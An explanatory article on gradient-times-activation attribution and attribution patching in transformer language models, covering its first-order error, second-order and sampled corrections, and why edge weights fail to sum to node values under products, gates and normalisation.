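# Gradient-Times-Activation Attribution in Transformers: Its First-Order Error, Why Its Edge Weights Do Not Add Up, and the Alternatives

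## What a gradient-times-activation score is

Gradient-times-activation attribution estimates how much one internal part of a neural network contributes to the network's output or to another internal part. A researcher runs the network on some input, records the number the part produces (its activation), and multiplies it by a gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes. The product is the part's score. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out the algorithms networks have learned, apply the method mostly to transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models. Older work on image classifiers calls the same product gradient × input.

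The part can be almost anything with a numerical value, such as a neuron, an attention head, a learned feature, or a piece of a weight matrix. The word "node" covers all of these.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it produces a number, called a logit, for every token that might come next, and a higher logit means the token is more likely. Between input and output, the model carries a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, at each position. This vector is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. The stream starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum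 of the original encoding and the outputs of all earlier layers. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final state into logits. Attribution relies heavily on this additive structure, because the input to any late component is exactly the sum of contributions from earlier ones.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and their outputs are added together. A head multiplies the stream at every position by three learned matrices to produce a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. To compute its output at position i, the head takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at i and at each earlier position, divides each result by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies a softmax. The softmax exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and sum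 to 1. For example, inputs of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12. These weights are called the attention pattern, and they determine how much each position contributes to the output. The head averages the value vectors using these weights, and a fourth matrix maps the average back into the stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes the output at position i as Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W_V W_O, where aᵢⱼ is the weight on position j and xⱼ is the stream at that position.

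MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on each position separately. The classic form is g(x W_in) W_out. Multiplying the input x by W_in produces a long list of numbers. Applying the nonlinear function g to each number gives the neuron activations, which W_out maps back into the stream. The simplest choice of g is the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and keeps positive ones unchanged. Language models now widely use a gated form instead, according to *ViT-5* (2026), a paper on image transformers. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020) gives the usual version, SwiGLU, as (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂, where Swish is a smooth function similar to the ReLU and ⊗ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden value in a gated layer is therefore a product of two quantities that both depend on the input.

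Modern models normalise the stream before each layer. LayerNorm subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, Zhang and Sennrich (2019) proposed dropping the mean subtraction and dividing by the root mean square of the entries. They measured comparable quality with 7% to 64% less running time. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that most open-weight language models since 2023 have adopted the change, including Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. In both versions, the normalisation denominator depends on the whole vector, so a change in one contribution to the stream can rescale all the others.

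Most of what remains is matrix multiplication and addition. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, counts five main sources of non-linearity in a transformer: the attention softmax, the product of attention pattern and values, the MLP activation function, normalisation, and the final softmax that turns logits into probabilities. (The dot product of query and key, and the product inside a gated MLP, also multiply two changing quantities together.)

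### Activation patching

Activation patching is the direct way to find out what a node does. A researcher replaces the node's activation with a baseline value, runs the rest of the network from there, and measures the change in the output. The baseline may be zero (often called zero ablation), an average over many inputs (mean ablation), or the value that the same node takes on a second prompt.

Nanda illustrates the two-prompt version with a sentence-completion task. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which "Mary" naturally completes. The corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Mary", so the natural completion becomes "John". The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and stores every activation, then runs it on the corrupted prompt with one activation overwritten by its stored clean value. The researcher then measures the logit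 of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Taking the difference cancels the effect of any part of the model that raises the logits of all names equally.

This procedure shows where the relevant information is in the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. In early layers, restoring the stream at the one word that differs between the prompts (the second "John" of the clean prompt) is enough to recover the clean answer. Around layers 7 and 8, the position where restoring the stream recovers the answer shifts to the end of the sentence.

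Patching can also put corrupted values into the clean run, which measures something different. Suppose either A or B is enough to produce the output. Restoring one of them in a corrupted run recovers the answer, while corrupting one of them in a clean run changes nothing. If the output needs both A and B, restoring only one changes nothing, while corrupting only one loses the answer. So patching clean values into a corrupted run tests whether a node is sufficient, and patching corrupted values into a clean run tests whether it is necessary.

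*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind, uses the second direction. It defines a node's effect as the metric after the patch minus the metric before it. This is y(a′) − y(a), where y is the metric, a is the node's actual activation and a′ is its baseline. Everything downstream of the node responds to the change.

### The score and a worked example

The gradient of an output y with respect to an activation a, written ∂y/∂a, measures how sensitive y is to small changes in a. If raising a by 0.01 raises y by 0.03, the gradient is 3. Training uses gradients with respect to the network's weights, whereas attribution holds the weights fixed and uses gradients with respect to activations. Backpropagation computes the gradient for every activation in a single sweep, called the backward pass, which works from the output back to the input and multiplies local sensitivities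 layer by layer. An ordinary run of the model is called a forward pass.

The gradient-times-activation score of a node is

a · ∂y/∂a

and its baseline form is

(a − a′) · ∂y/∂a.

The first score is the second with a baseline of zero. Both take the gradient at the actual value a and assume that the output changes linearly between a and a′. A positive score means that the node's actual value raises the output above what the baseline would give. Patching in the baseline should then lower the output by the size of the score, so the estimated patching effect is the score with its sign reversed, (a′ − a) · ∂y/∂a. When a is a vector, such as a head's output, the product is a dot product.

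Take a unit with two inputs, y = 3a₁ − 2a₂ + 1, and let a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 1, so that y = 5. The gradients are 3 and −2, and the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × (−2) = −2. To check the first, set a₁ to zero and recompute: y becomes −1, a drop of exactly 6. Setting a₂ to zero gives y = 7, a rise of 2, which matches the score of −2. Other baselines work equally well. With a₁′ = 0.5 the score is (2 − 0.5) × 3 = 4.5, and the recomputed output is 0.5, which is 4.5 below 5. The score is exact because the slope of y is the same everywhere. On a curved function the slope at a need not hold all the way to a′, and the score becomes an approximation. (The two zero-baseline scores sum to 4 and not to 5, since the constant term belongs to neither input.)

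Attribution patching uses the baseline form to estimate what activation patching would measure. Nanda patches clean values into the corrupted run, so the gradient comes from the corrupted run and the estimated effect is (clean − corrupted) × corrupted gradient. Kramár and colleagues patch corrupted values into the clean run and take the gradient from the clean run. In a non-linear network, the two versions can give the same node different scores, even after accounting for the change of sign.

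### Three scores that share a name

Papers use "gradient times activation", or a similar phrase, for three different quantities. A small network shows how they differ. Let node a have the value 2 and feed a node b = 3a, and let the output be y = 4b + 5a, so that a affects the output both directly and through b. All baselines are zero. Then b = 6 and y = 34.

A node's score for its effect on the output uses the full gradient of y with respect to a, which includes both routes and equals 4 × 3 + 5 = 17. The score is 2 × 17 = 34. Attribution patching computes this score for nodes.

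Edge attribution patching scores a connection by multiplying the change in the upstream node by the gradient of the output metric at the downstream node's input. For the edge from a to b, y changes at a rate of 4 × 3 = 12 with respect to the copy of a that goes into b, so the edge scores 2 × 12 = 24. The remaining 10 is the score of the edge that runs straight from a to the output. For transformers, Nanda suggests imagining a copy of the residual stream, made just before the downstream component and fed only to that component, while everything else receives the original. The score uses the gradient with respect to this copy.

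One such gradient is enough for every edge that enters the component. As Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024) explain in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, the paper that named the edge method, the component's input is the sum of what the incoming edges carry, so a small change to any one edge has the same effect as an equal change to the sum. An ordinary backward pass computes the gradients, and dot products then give the scores for all pairs of components. Each attention head counts as three destinations, because its queries, keys and values each take their own input from the stream.

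The third quantity is the node-to-node score (∂b/∂a) · a, which estimates how much a contributes to b. In the example it is 3 × 2 = 6, the whole value of b. It does not involve the output, and it has the same units as b. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) uses this form to draw graphs of parameter subcomponents, simple pieces into which it splits a model's weight matrices.

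The node-to-node score and the edge attribution score are both edge weights in the broad sense, and they are easy to confuse. An edge can have a large node-to-node score and still hardly affect the answer. If y changed with b at a rate of 0.01 instead of 4, the node-to-node score would still be 6, but the edge attribution score would fall to 0.06. The derivative ∂b/∂a is also ambiguous, because it may count only the direct connection from a to b or every route between them.

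### The cost argument

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every node it tests. Attribution patching needs only three passes for a pair of prompts, with one forward pass on each prompt to obtain a and a′ and one backward pass to obtain the gradients. If the baseline is zero, it needs only one forward pass and the backward pass. Every score can then be computed by subtracting and multiplying the stored values.

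Nanda estimates that the gradient method is roughly 30,000 times faster than activation patching on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. The gradient method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. The speed-up is larger for finer nodes. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla 70B on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, and researchers usually want an average over many prompt pairs. Even GPT-2 Small has on the order of 10,000 edges between its components, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes, and activation patching needs one run for each.

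The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of gradients, as Nanda concedes, because nobody has to patch every head at every position. One can patch each head at all positions at once, then test individual positions only for the heads that matter. No such shortcut reduces the number of passes to three, though. Gradient scores are quick to compute but approximate, so Nanda treats them as a source of hypotheses for more rigorous methods to test. Kramár and colleagues rank all nodes by estimated effect, then run activation patching down the list. Ranking a node too high wastes one patching run, but ranking it too low is a more serious error because the node may never be tested.

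### From pixels to edges

The idea is older than language models. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed the gradient of an image classifier's class score with respect to each pixel and displayed the result as a saliency map, in which a pixel is brighter if a small change to it would alter the score more. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) reported that multiplying the gradient by the input substantially improved such maps, and identified the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. The paper discussed this product mainly as a rival to its own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with a "reference" value, much as the baseline form does. Ferrando and colleagues credit gradient × input to Denil and colleagues (2015). For activations inside the network, Kramár and colleagues trace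 the first-order estimate to Figurnov and colleagues (2016) and Molchanov and colleagues (2017).

Nanda applied the estimate to transformers to approximate activation patching. The write-up, which later papers date to 2022 or 2023, included the formula for edges. In a 2023 preprint, Syed and colleagues turned that formula into an algorithm for finding circuits, the small subnetworks that perform particular tasks. The algorithm scores every edge, averages the absolute scores over many prompt pairs, and keeps the top k edges.

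They compared edge attribution patching with Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which goes through the graph edge by edge and deletes an edge if actually patching it barely changes the task metric. They tested how well each method recovered circuits that earlier researchers had worked out for three tasks. The first was the John-and-Mary task. In the second, Greater-Than, the model completes a range of years with a later year, and in the third, Docstring, it fills in the documentation of a Python function. Edge attribution patching recovered the known circuits best on the first two. On Docstring, ACDC did better when it used KL divergence, which measures how far the model's whole output distribution has shifted.

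This result was surprising because the gradient method only approximates the patching that ACDC performs exactly. Accuracy does not explain it, since on Docstring the estimates tracked true patching effects only loosely, with an R² of 0.27. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) attributes the success to ranking, because a method can recover a circuit by placing the right edges near the top even if it misjudges the size of their effects. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the circuits found by hand, which served as the benchmark, contain mistakes. They found that running ACDC on the edges that survived the gradient step worked better on Docstring than the gradient step alone, and recommended using the gradient step first and then ACDC.

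Both methods are still used, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, includes both so that users can check one against the other. Much of the research since then has tried to correct the gradient estimate. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) lists corrections that average the gradient along a path, add second-order terms, or change how gradients pass through softmax and normalisation.

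## What the first-order approximation leaves out

The score is an inaccurate estimate of a patch's effect when the output curves between a node's actual value and its baseline. Taylor's theorem, which writes a smooth function near a point as a straight line plus successively finer corrections, gives the size of the error.

Write δ = a′ − a for the shift that a patch makes. The true effect of the patch is

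y(a + δ) − y(a) = ∇y · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

where ∇y is the gradient at a. The first term on the right is the attribution-patching estimate, which is the score with its sign reversed. The other terms are the error.

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope with respect to aᵢ changes as aⱼ changes, so in a linear network every entry is zero. The expression δᵀHδ multiplies each entry Hᵢⱼ by δᵢδⱼ and adds up the products. It measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the patch. When a node is a single number, the expression is the second derivative times δ².

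Doubling the shift in an activation doubles the first-order estimate, but it quadruples the omitted quadratic term and multiplies the cubic term by eight. The approximation should therefore work best for small patches, and Nanda found roughly this in GPT-2 Small. The estimates agreed well with activation patching for head outputs, queries, keys and values, but badly for the whole residual stream and the output of the first MLP layer. Whether a patch is small depends on the size of the shift relative to the rest of the stream, because normalisation rescales the whole vector.

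### Curvature, saturation and redundancy

For y = x² at x = 3, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 2x = 6, so the score is 3 × 6 = 18. Setting x to 0 lowers y from 9 to 0, so the true effect is 9, half the score. The difference is the quadratic term, which is ½ × 2 × 9 = 9 for δ = −3 and a second derivative of 2. Including it changes the estimated change in y from −18 to −9, which is exact because x² has no higher-order terms. Using the gradient at the baseline, which is 0, would give a score of 0 and underestimate the effect by 9.

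Adding higher-order terms does not always reduce the error. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses the example y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, with a baseline of 0, the function has saturated, so the gradient and the score are both 0, although the true effect is 1. All higher derivatives are also 0 there, so no Taylor expansion at that point can capture the slope below x = 1. A first-order estimate from the baseline overshoots, because the slope of 1 times the shift of 2 gives 2.

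The score can miss an effect on a plateau, and it can also overstate one just past a threshold. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example y = ReLU(x − 10). At x = 9.99 the score is 0. At x = 10.01 the slope is 1 and the score jumps to 10.01, although the output has risen only to 0.01.

GPT-2 and the open Pythia models use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. GELU is not perfectly flat at very negative inputs, but its slope there still poorly predicts the effect of a large change. Suppose a patch raises a neuron's input from −3 to 1. The neuron's output rises by about 0.845. The slope at −3 is −0.012, so the first-order estimate is 4 × (−0.012), or about −0.048. The second derivative at −3 is −0.031, so the quadratic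 term is ½ × (−0.031) × 16, or about −0.248. Adding this term gives an estimate of −0.296, which is even further from the actual change.

Kramár and colleagues identify flat regions, especially in the attention softmax, and cancellation as the two main causes of false negatives in attribution patching. As an example of cancellation, suppose a node raises the output by 10 along one route and lowers it by 9 along another, for a net effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the effect along the second route by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

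Redundancy causes a different problem. Let y = min(1, x₁ + x₂) with both inputs at 1, a case that Shrikumar and colleagues build from a small ReLU network. Both gradients are 0, so both scores are 0. These scores are correct for each input alone, since setting either one to 0 leaves y at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers y to 0. Activation patching one input at a time would miss this too, so the problem comes from testing inputs separately, not from the linear approximation. This example fits Nanda's argument that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails.

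The reverse case is a product, y = x₁x₂, with both inputs at 0. Both gradients are 0, and raising either input alone to 1 leaves y at 0, but raising both gives y = 1. The whole effect comes from the off-diagonal entry of the Hessian, H₁₂ = 1, which matters only when both inputs change. In the John-and-Mary task, the attention heads that copy the right name to the output work like this. They combine a query, which encodes the repeated name, with keys, which encode the names at earlier positions. Nanda advises choosing prompts that differ in a single feature, so that the other factor in the product is already present.

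Linearisation error can be useful when searching for relevant heads. GPT-2 Small has backup heads, which take over when a researcher ablates a name-copying head. Nanda suggests that the non-linear adjustments behind this backup behaviour nearly cancel out over a full patch but not at its start. A gradient can therefore flag a redundant head that activation patching would miss.

### Metrics whose gradient is zero

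With some output metrics, every score is zero. Researchers often measure a patch's effect by the KL divergence between the patched and unpatched output distributions, because it applies to any task. This divergence is never negative and equals 0 without a patch, so the unpatched run is at a minimum, where the gradient of the divergence with respect to the output is zero. Backpropagation multiplies by this gradient when computing each node's gradient, so those are zero as well.

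The patches still affect the divergence, but only through second-order and higher terms. Suppose a model gives two tokens a probability of one half each, and a patch shifts the difference between their logits by t. For small t, the divergence is close to t²/8. The actual divergence is about 0.12 at t = 1 and 0.43 at t = 2, while the first-order estimate is 0 in both cases.

Syed and colleagues avoid the problem by using task-specific metrics, such as the difference between two logits, with edge attribution patching. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, keep KL divergence usable by taking gradients at blends of the two prompts, where the divergence is not at its minimum.

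### Where the error comes from

Toy functions show how the approximation can fail, but not which non-linearities cause the error in a real model. Zhang and Wang (2026) studied this in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They considered two possible sources of error in an MLP neuron's score: the neuron's own activation function f and the rest of the network downstream.

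If the error came mainly from f, one could estimate the missing quadratic term as ½ f″(z)δ², where z is the neuron's input. This local correction needs no extra passes through the network. Zhang and Wang compared f″(z) with the second derivative of the output metric with respect to z, which includes the effects of everything downstream. Across three model families, the network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Applying the local correction produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They conclude that the main error comes from the downstream network's response, so fixes aimed at local non-linearity are incomplete.

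For attention heads this is convincing. A head's output goes into the residual stream without passing through an activation function of its own, so any curvature must arise downstream. For MLP neurons, the conclusion goes further than the evidence. The chain rule splits the network-level second derivative into two parts:

d²y/dz² = (dy/df) · f″(z) + (d²y/df²) · f′(z)²

The first part is the local curvature multiplied by the downstream slope dy/df, and the second is the downstream curvature. The local correction, as the paper states it, omits dy/df, which can differ in size and sign between neurons, so a low correlation would be unsurprising even if the first part dominated.

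Zhang and Wang's measurements suggest that it often matters. They scored neurons both before and after the activation function f. For a given pair of prompts, patching a neuron's input has the same true effect as patching its output, because the patched input produces exactly the patched output. Only the gradient estimates differ, since the estimate at the input also linearises f. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error was 35.4% before the activation function and 6.2% after it. In Pythia-410M, it was 35.2% before and 4.3% after. Most of the error in the scores taken before the activation function must therefore come from linearising f.

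The two findings are compatible because the curvature of f at the starting point can be a poor guide to its behaviour over a long shift, as in the GELU example, where the local correction had the wrong sign. In practice, neurons scored after the activation function are already close to linear, and a second-order correction reduced their error by only 2% to 7%.

### Predicting which scores are unreliable

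To identify bad estimates without patching every node, Zhang and Wang define a reliability score, the size of the quadratic term relative to the first-order estimate:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇y · δ|)

A higher R means a less reliable estimate, despite the name. For x² at x = 3, R is 9/18 = 0.5, and the estimate is off by half its own size. For the GELU neuron, R is about 5, while the actual error is nearly 19 times the estimate. R understates the error here but is still high enough to show that the estimate is unreliable. On the flat part of the saturated ReLU function, R is 0/0. Zhang and Wang flag any node whose estimate is exactly zero, which catches this case along with nodes that really have no effect.

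R tracks the relative error closely only when the curvature stays fairly constant over the patch. If the Hessian changes at a rate of at most L along the path, the error left after the quadratic term is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. Zhang and Wang estimated L by probing the Hessian at three points on each path. The resulting bound held for 82% of the head–prompt pairs they tested in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B. It failed for the rest because three probes can underestimate L.

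They tested R as a detector on 3,600 attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error exceeded 50%. A random bad estimate had a higher R than a random good one 70% of the time (an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is chance). Flagging every node with R above 0.3 caught 89% of the bad estimates, but it flagged 40% of all nodes, and only 36% of those had bad estimates. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, so a flagged estimate was slightly more than twice as likely to be bad as an average one. When they excluded the quarter of nodes with the smallest shifts or the smallest true effects, the AUC exceeded 0.97 in every model they evaluated.

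### Adding the second-order term

The obvious correction is to add ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. Computing the full Hessian would take a lot of computation, since for a residual stream vector of 768 numbers, as in GPT-2 Small, it has almost 590,000 entries. But the correction requires only the product Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product, which takes two backward passes. The first computes the gradient ∇y and keeps a record of the calculation. The second differentiates the dot product of ∇y and δ with respect to the activation, treating δ as a constant. The result is Hδ, and half its dot product with δ is the correction.

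One such correction lowered the median error for attention heads from 4.1% to 1.1% in Pythia-410M and from 5.4% to 0.5% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. For neurons scored before the activation function in Pythia-410M, it lowered the error from 35.2% to 11.7%.

The one-step correction can also overshoot. The clearest case is Pythia-410M on indirect object identification (the John-and-Mary task). Zhang and Wang measured the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. The correction raised this error from 22.3% for the plain estimate to 47.5%, because the shifts were so large that the curvature at the starting point no longer described the path.

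Their remedy is to divide δ into K equal steps. At each step the program sets the node to the next intermediate value, recomputes the gradient and the Hessian-vector product there, and adds both contributions to a running total. In theory, the bound on the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/K². The GELU neuron shows how this works. One second-order step from −3 to 1 gives −0.296, but four steps of length 1 give about 0.77, close to the true change of 0.845, because the later steps start where the function has begun to rise. On the Pythia task, five steps brought the error down to 18.0%, and more than ten added little. (Integrated gradients also samples several points on the path, but it averages plain gradients.)

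The computation required is a more serious limitation than the description of the method suggests. Zhang and Wang propose using R to select which nodes to correct. But computing R already requires the Hessian-vector product, which gives the one-step correction with no further computation, so the selection can save only the additional steps. More fundamentally, patching one node exactly takes a single forward pass, while correcting one node takes a forward pass and two backward passes. The correction can take less computation than exact patching only if one calculation serves many nodes at once.

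Zhang and Wang describe computing the products for all components together and reading off each component's share. However, a joint product gives node i the sum of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ over every node j. This sum includes the off-diagonal interactions, as in the x₁x₂ example, whereas the effect of patching node i alone depends only on Hᵢᵢ. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, a follow-up by the same two researchers and a third, measured these interactions in Qwen3-8B. The median ratio of a head's interactions to its own curvature was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77 among all 1,152.

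The follow-up also timed the methods on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B. Correcting 256 neurons in a layer took about 19 seconds with one step and more than 130 seconds with four. Exact patching, which the correction was meant to replace, took 53 to 125 seconds for all 14,336 neurons in the layer, depending on the task, so it was faster than the four-step correction.

### Learning the error from a few exact patches

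The follow-up uses measurements instead of the Hessian. On a single prompt, the errors of many nodes often have the same sign. In about half of the Gemma cases, at least three quarters of the neurons in a layer had errors of the same sign. A small sample of exact patches can therefore reveal an error that the other estimates share.

The method makes 256 exact patches per layer. It uses 192 on the neurons with the largest scores and spreads the other 64 over neurons with high, medium and low scores. It then takes the median error of this sample of 64 and adds it to the estimate for every neuron it did not patch. On indirect object identification, this reduced the total error from 1.47% of the total effect to 0.95%, in under 3 seconds per layer. Using the same time only for exact patches of the top-scoring neurons reduced it to 1.29%.

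Errors also recur from prompt to prompt, so patching measurements on some prompts can correct average scores on others. For attention heads on a factual completion task, this correction reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models. On indirect object identification in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52%. The measurements were taken on prompts where the heads' scores were large, and the errors there may not have been typical.

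### When the plain score is good enough

The 1.47% figure also supports using the uncorrected method. The follow-up tested neurons in three models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on three tasks each. In seven of these nine combinations, uncorrected attribution patching had a total error within 2%. The estimates can be even more accurate for finer nodes. Zhang and Wang scored about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to split an activation vector into a few active features. The correlation between estimated and true effects was at least 0.9996.

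For attention heads, Zhang and Wang compared the rankings from plain attribution patching and activation patching as well as the values. They used Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It ranged from 0.35 (about 68% of pairs in the same order) for Pythia-410M on indirect object identification to 0.72 (about 86%) for Gemma-2-2B on factual completion. A one-step correction raised τ by at most 0.015, so curvature at the starting point explains little of the disagreement between the rankings.

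The top of the list is usually more accurate than these figures suggest, though single heads can still be badly misplaced. For indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, which has 144 heads, attribution patching's top 20 included 19 of the true top 20. It missed L4H11 (layer 4, head 11), which responds to repeated tokens, such as the second "John" in the example prompt. This head's true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest, but its estimated effect was 0.174, which ranked 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404, about half the true effect, and moved the head up to 12th place.

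## When edge weights add up and when they do not

Edge weights satisfy conservation, also called completeness, efficiency or summation to delta, when the weights entering a node sum to the node's value or, if the baseline is not zero, to the change in its value from the baseline. Conservation is a property of the scores as a group, whereas first-order error is a property of each score, and a set of scores can have either one without the other.

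Readers of a graph want conservation because it lets them read edge weights as shares of a node's value. If a node has the value 6 and one incoming edge has a weight of 3, the source supplies half of the node's value only if the remaining weights sum to 3. If they sum to 9, "half" has no clear meaning. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a system that describes attribution graphs automatically, treats a weight between two neurons as the amount of the target's activation that came from the source. It also drops neurons whose score is below 0.5% of the total of the traced logits. Both steps assume that the scores sum to the quantity they explain, and the system changes the backward pass to make this true.

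Bushnaq and colleagues describe their edge weights more cautiously, as first-order estimates of a contribution. They also multiply each weight by the source's causal importance, which removes edges from subcomponents that one could ablate without affecting the model's output. This keeps the graph relevant to the output, but it is another reason the weights need not sum to the target's value, since a subcomponent may supply a third of a target's activation and still have an edge weight of zero.

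### Euler's theorem

Whether the scores sum to the node's value depends on how the node responds when all its inputs grow in proportion. Suppose that multiplying every input by a positive number t multiplies the output by tᵏ, so that f(tx) = tᵏ f(x). Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree k. Euler's theorem states that its zero-baseline scores sum to k times the output. To prove it, differentiate both sides with respect to t, then set t = 1:

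Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(tx) = k tᵏ⁻¹ f(x)

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) = k f(x)

The left side of the second line is the sum of the scores. This sum is k times the output, so the scores add up to the output only when k = 1 or the output is zero. The function x² has degree 2, so its score at x = 3 was 18, twice its value of 9.

The table applies this to the layers from which transformers and older networks are built.

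| Layer | Example | Output | Scores | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, no bias | 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (2, 1) | 4 | 6 and −2 | 4 |
| ReLU, no bias | ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) at (2, 1) | 5 | 4 and 1 | 5 |
| ReLU with a bias | ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 3) at (2, 1) | 2 | 4 and 1 | 5 |
| Product | x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Smooth activation | SiLU(x) at 1 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

### Linear and ReLU layers

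Doubling the inputs of a linear map doubles its output, and the same is true of a ReLU, so both have degree 1. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) extends this to any activation function made of two straight pieces that meet at zero. A chain of degree-1 functions also has degree 1. Gradient-times-activation attributions therefore sum to the output in a ReLU network without biases, however deep it is, even though the network can be strongly non-linear. Hesse and colleagues removed the bias from every layer of standard architectures and found only a minor effect on accuracy in the two application domains they tried.

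With a bias, the output no longer scales in proportion to the inputs, because the bias stays the same when the inputs grow. In the table's third row, the scores sum to 5, which is the output (2) minus the bias (−3). In general, the scores of a ReLU network with biases sum to the output minus the bias terms, each multiplied by the weights that carry it to the output.

A nearby baseline can make the scores add up. With a baseline of (1.5, 1), the unit's value is 1, so the change to explain is 2 − 1 = 1. The scores are (2 − 1.5) × 2 = 1 and (1 − 1) × 1 = 0, which sum to 1. The bias cancels because it contributes equally at both points. The scores add up whenever the function is a straight line between the baseline and the actual inputs. With a baseline of zero, the unit crosses its threshold between those points, and the scores sum to more than the change in its value.

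### Products and gates

Gradient-times-activation gives each factor in a product a score equal to the whole output, since x₁ · ∂(x₁x₂)/∂x₁ = x₁x₂. The scores therefore sum to twice the output when there are two factors and three times the output when there are three.

This matters for the gated MLPs of modern language models. One of the two factors in such a layer passes through SiLU (also called Swish), which multiplies its input z by the sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In a second paper, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, simplify the layer by holding the sigmoid factor at its observed value s. The hidden activations become

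h(x) = s ⊙ W_gate x ⊙ W_up x

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. This has degree 2, so the scores for each hidden neuron sum to exactly twice its value, whatever the weights. *MambaLRP* (2024) derives the same result for the gates in Mamba, a language-model architecture that does not use attention, and calls it a "spurious doubling of relevance".

The doubling occurs only if both factors count as functions of the inputs. If a researcher treats one factor as a constant, the other gets a score equal to the full product, so the scores add up to the product. But this choice assumes from the start that the constant factor deserves no credit.

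### Smooth activations

SiLU has no fixed degree. Its score divided by its value is 1 + z(1 − σ(z)), which changes with z. The ratio is 1.27 at z = 1 and 1.07 at z = 4. It approaches 1 for large positive z because SiLU is close to a straight line through the origin there. For negative z, the ratio is below 1 and becomes negative as z decreases further. At z = −3, SiLU's value is −0.14 but its score is +0.26.

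The overcount is exactly twofold only under the simplification that holds the sigmoid factor fixed. In a real gated neuron, that factor varies, so both effects apply and the scores sum to 2 + z(1 − σ(z)) times the neuron's value. If both factors receive an input of 1, the value is 0.73 and the scores sum to 1.66. If the gate's input is −3 and the other input is still 1, the value is −0.14 and the scores sum to 0.12.

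Normalisation is an extreme case. Scaling all its inputs by the same factor leaves its output almost unchanged, so its degree of homogeneity is about 0 and the scores through it sum to almost zero.

### How the errors compound

When one function feeds another, their degrees multiply. For example, let a = x², b = a² and y = b², so that y = x⁸. At x = 1, every quantity equals 1, but the score of x for its effect on y is 8, so three successive products overcount the effect eightfold.

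The intermediate scores are also misleading. With y as the output, b scores 2, a scores 4 and x scores 8, although setting any one of these nodes to zero lowers y from 1 to 0. Earlier nodes look more important only because more products lie between them and the output. This is hard to see in a graph of node-to-node scores, because each edge (x to a, a to b, b to y) overcounts only twofold. The eightfold error appears when a reader multiplies the ratios along the path, or when a backward pass runs through all three steps.

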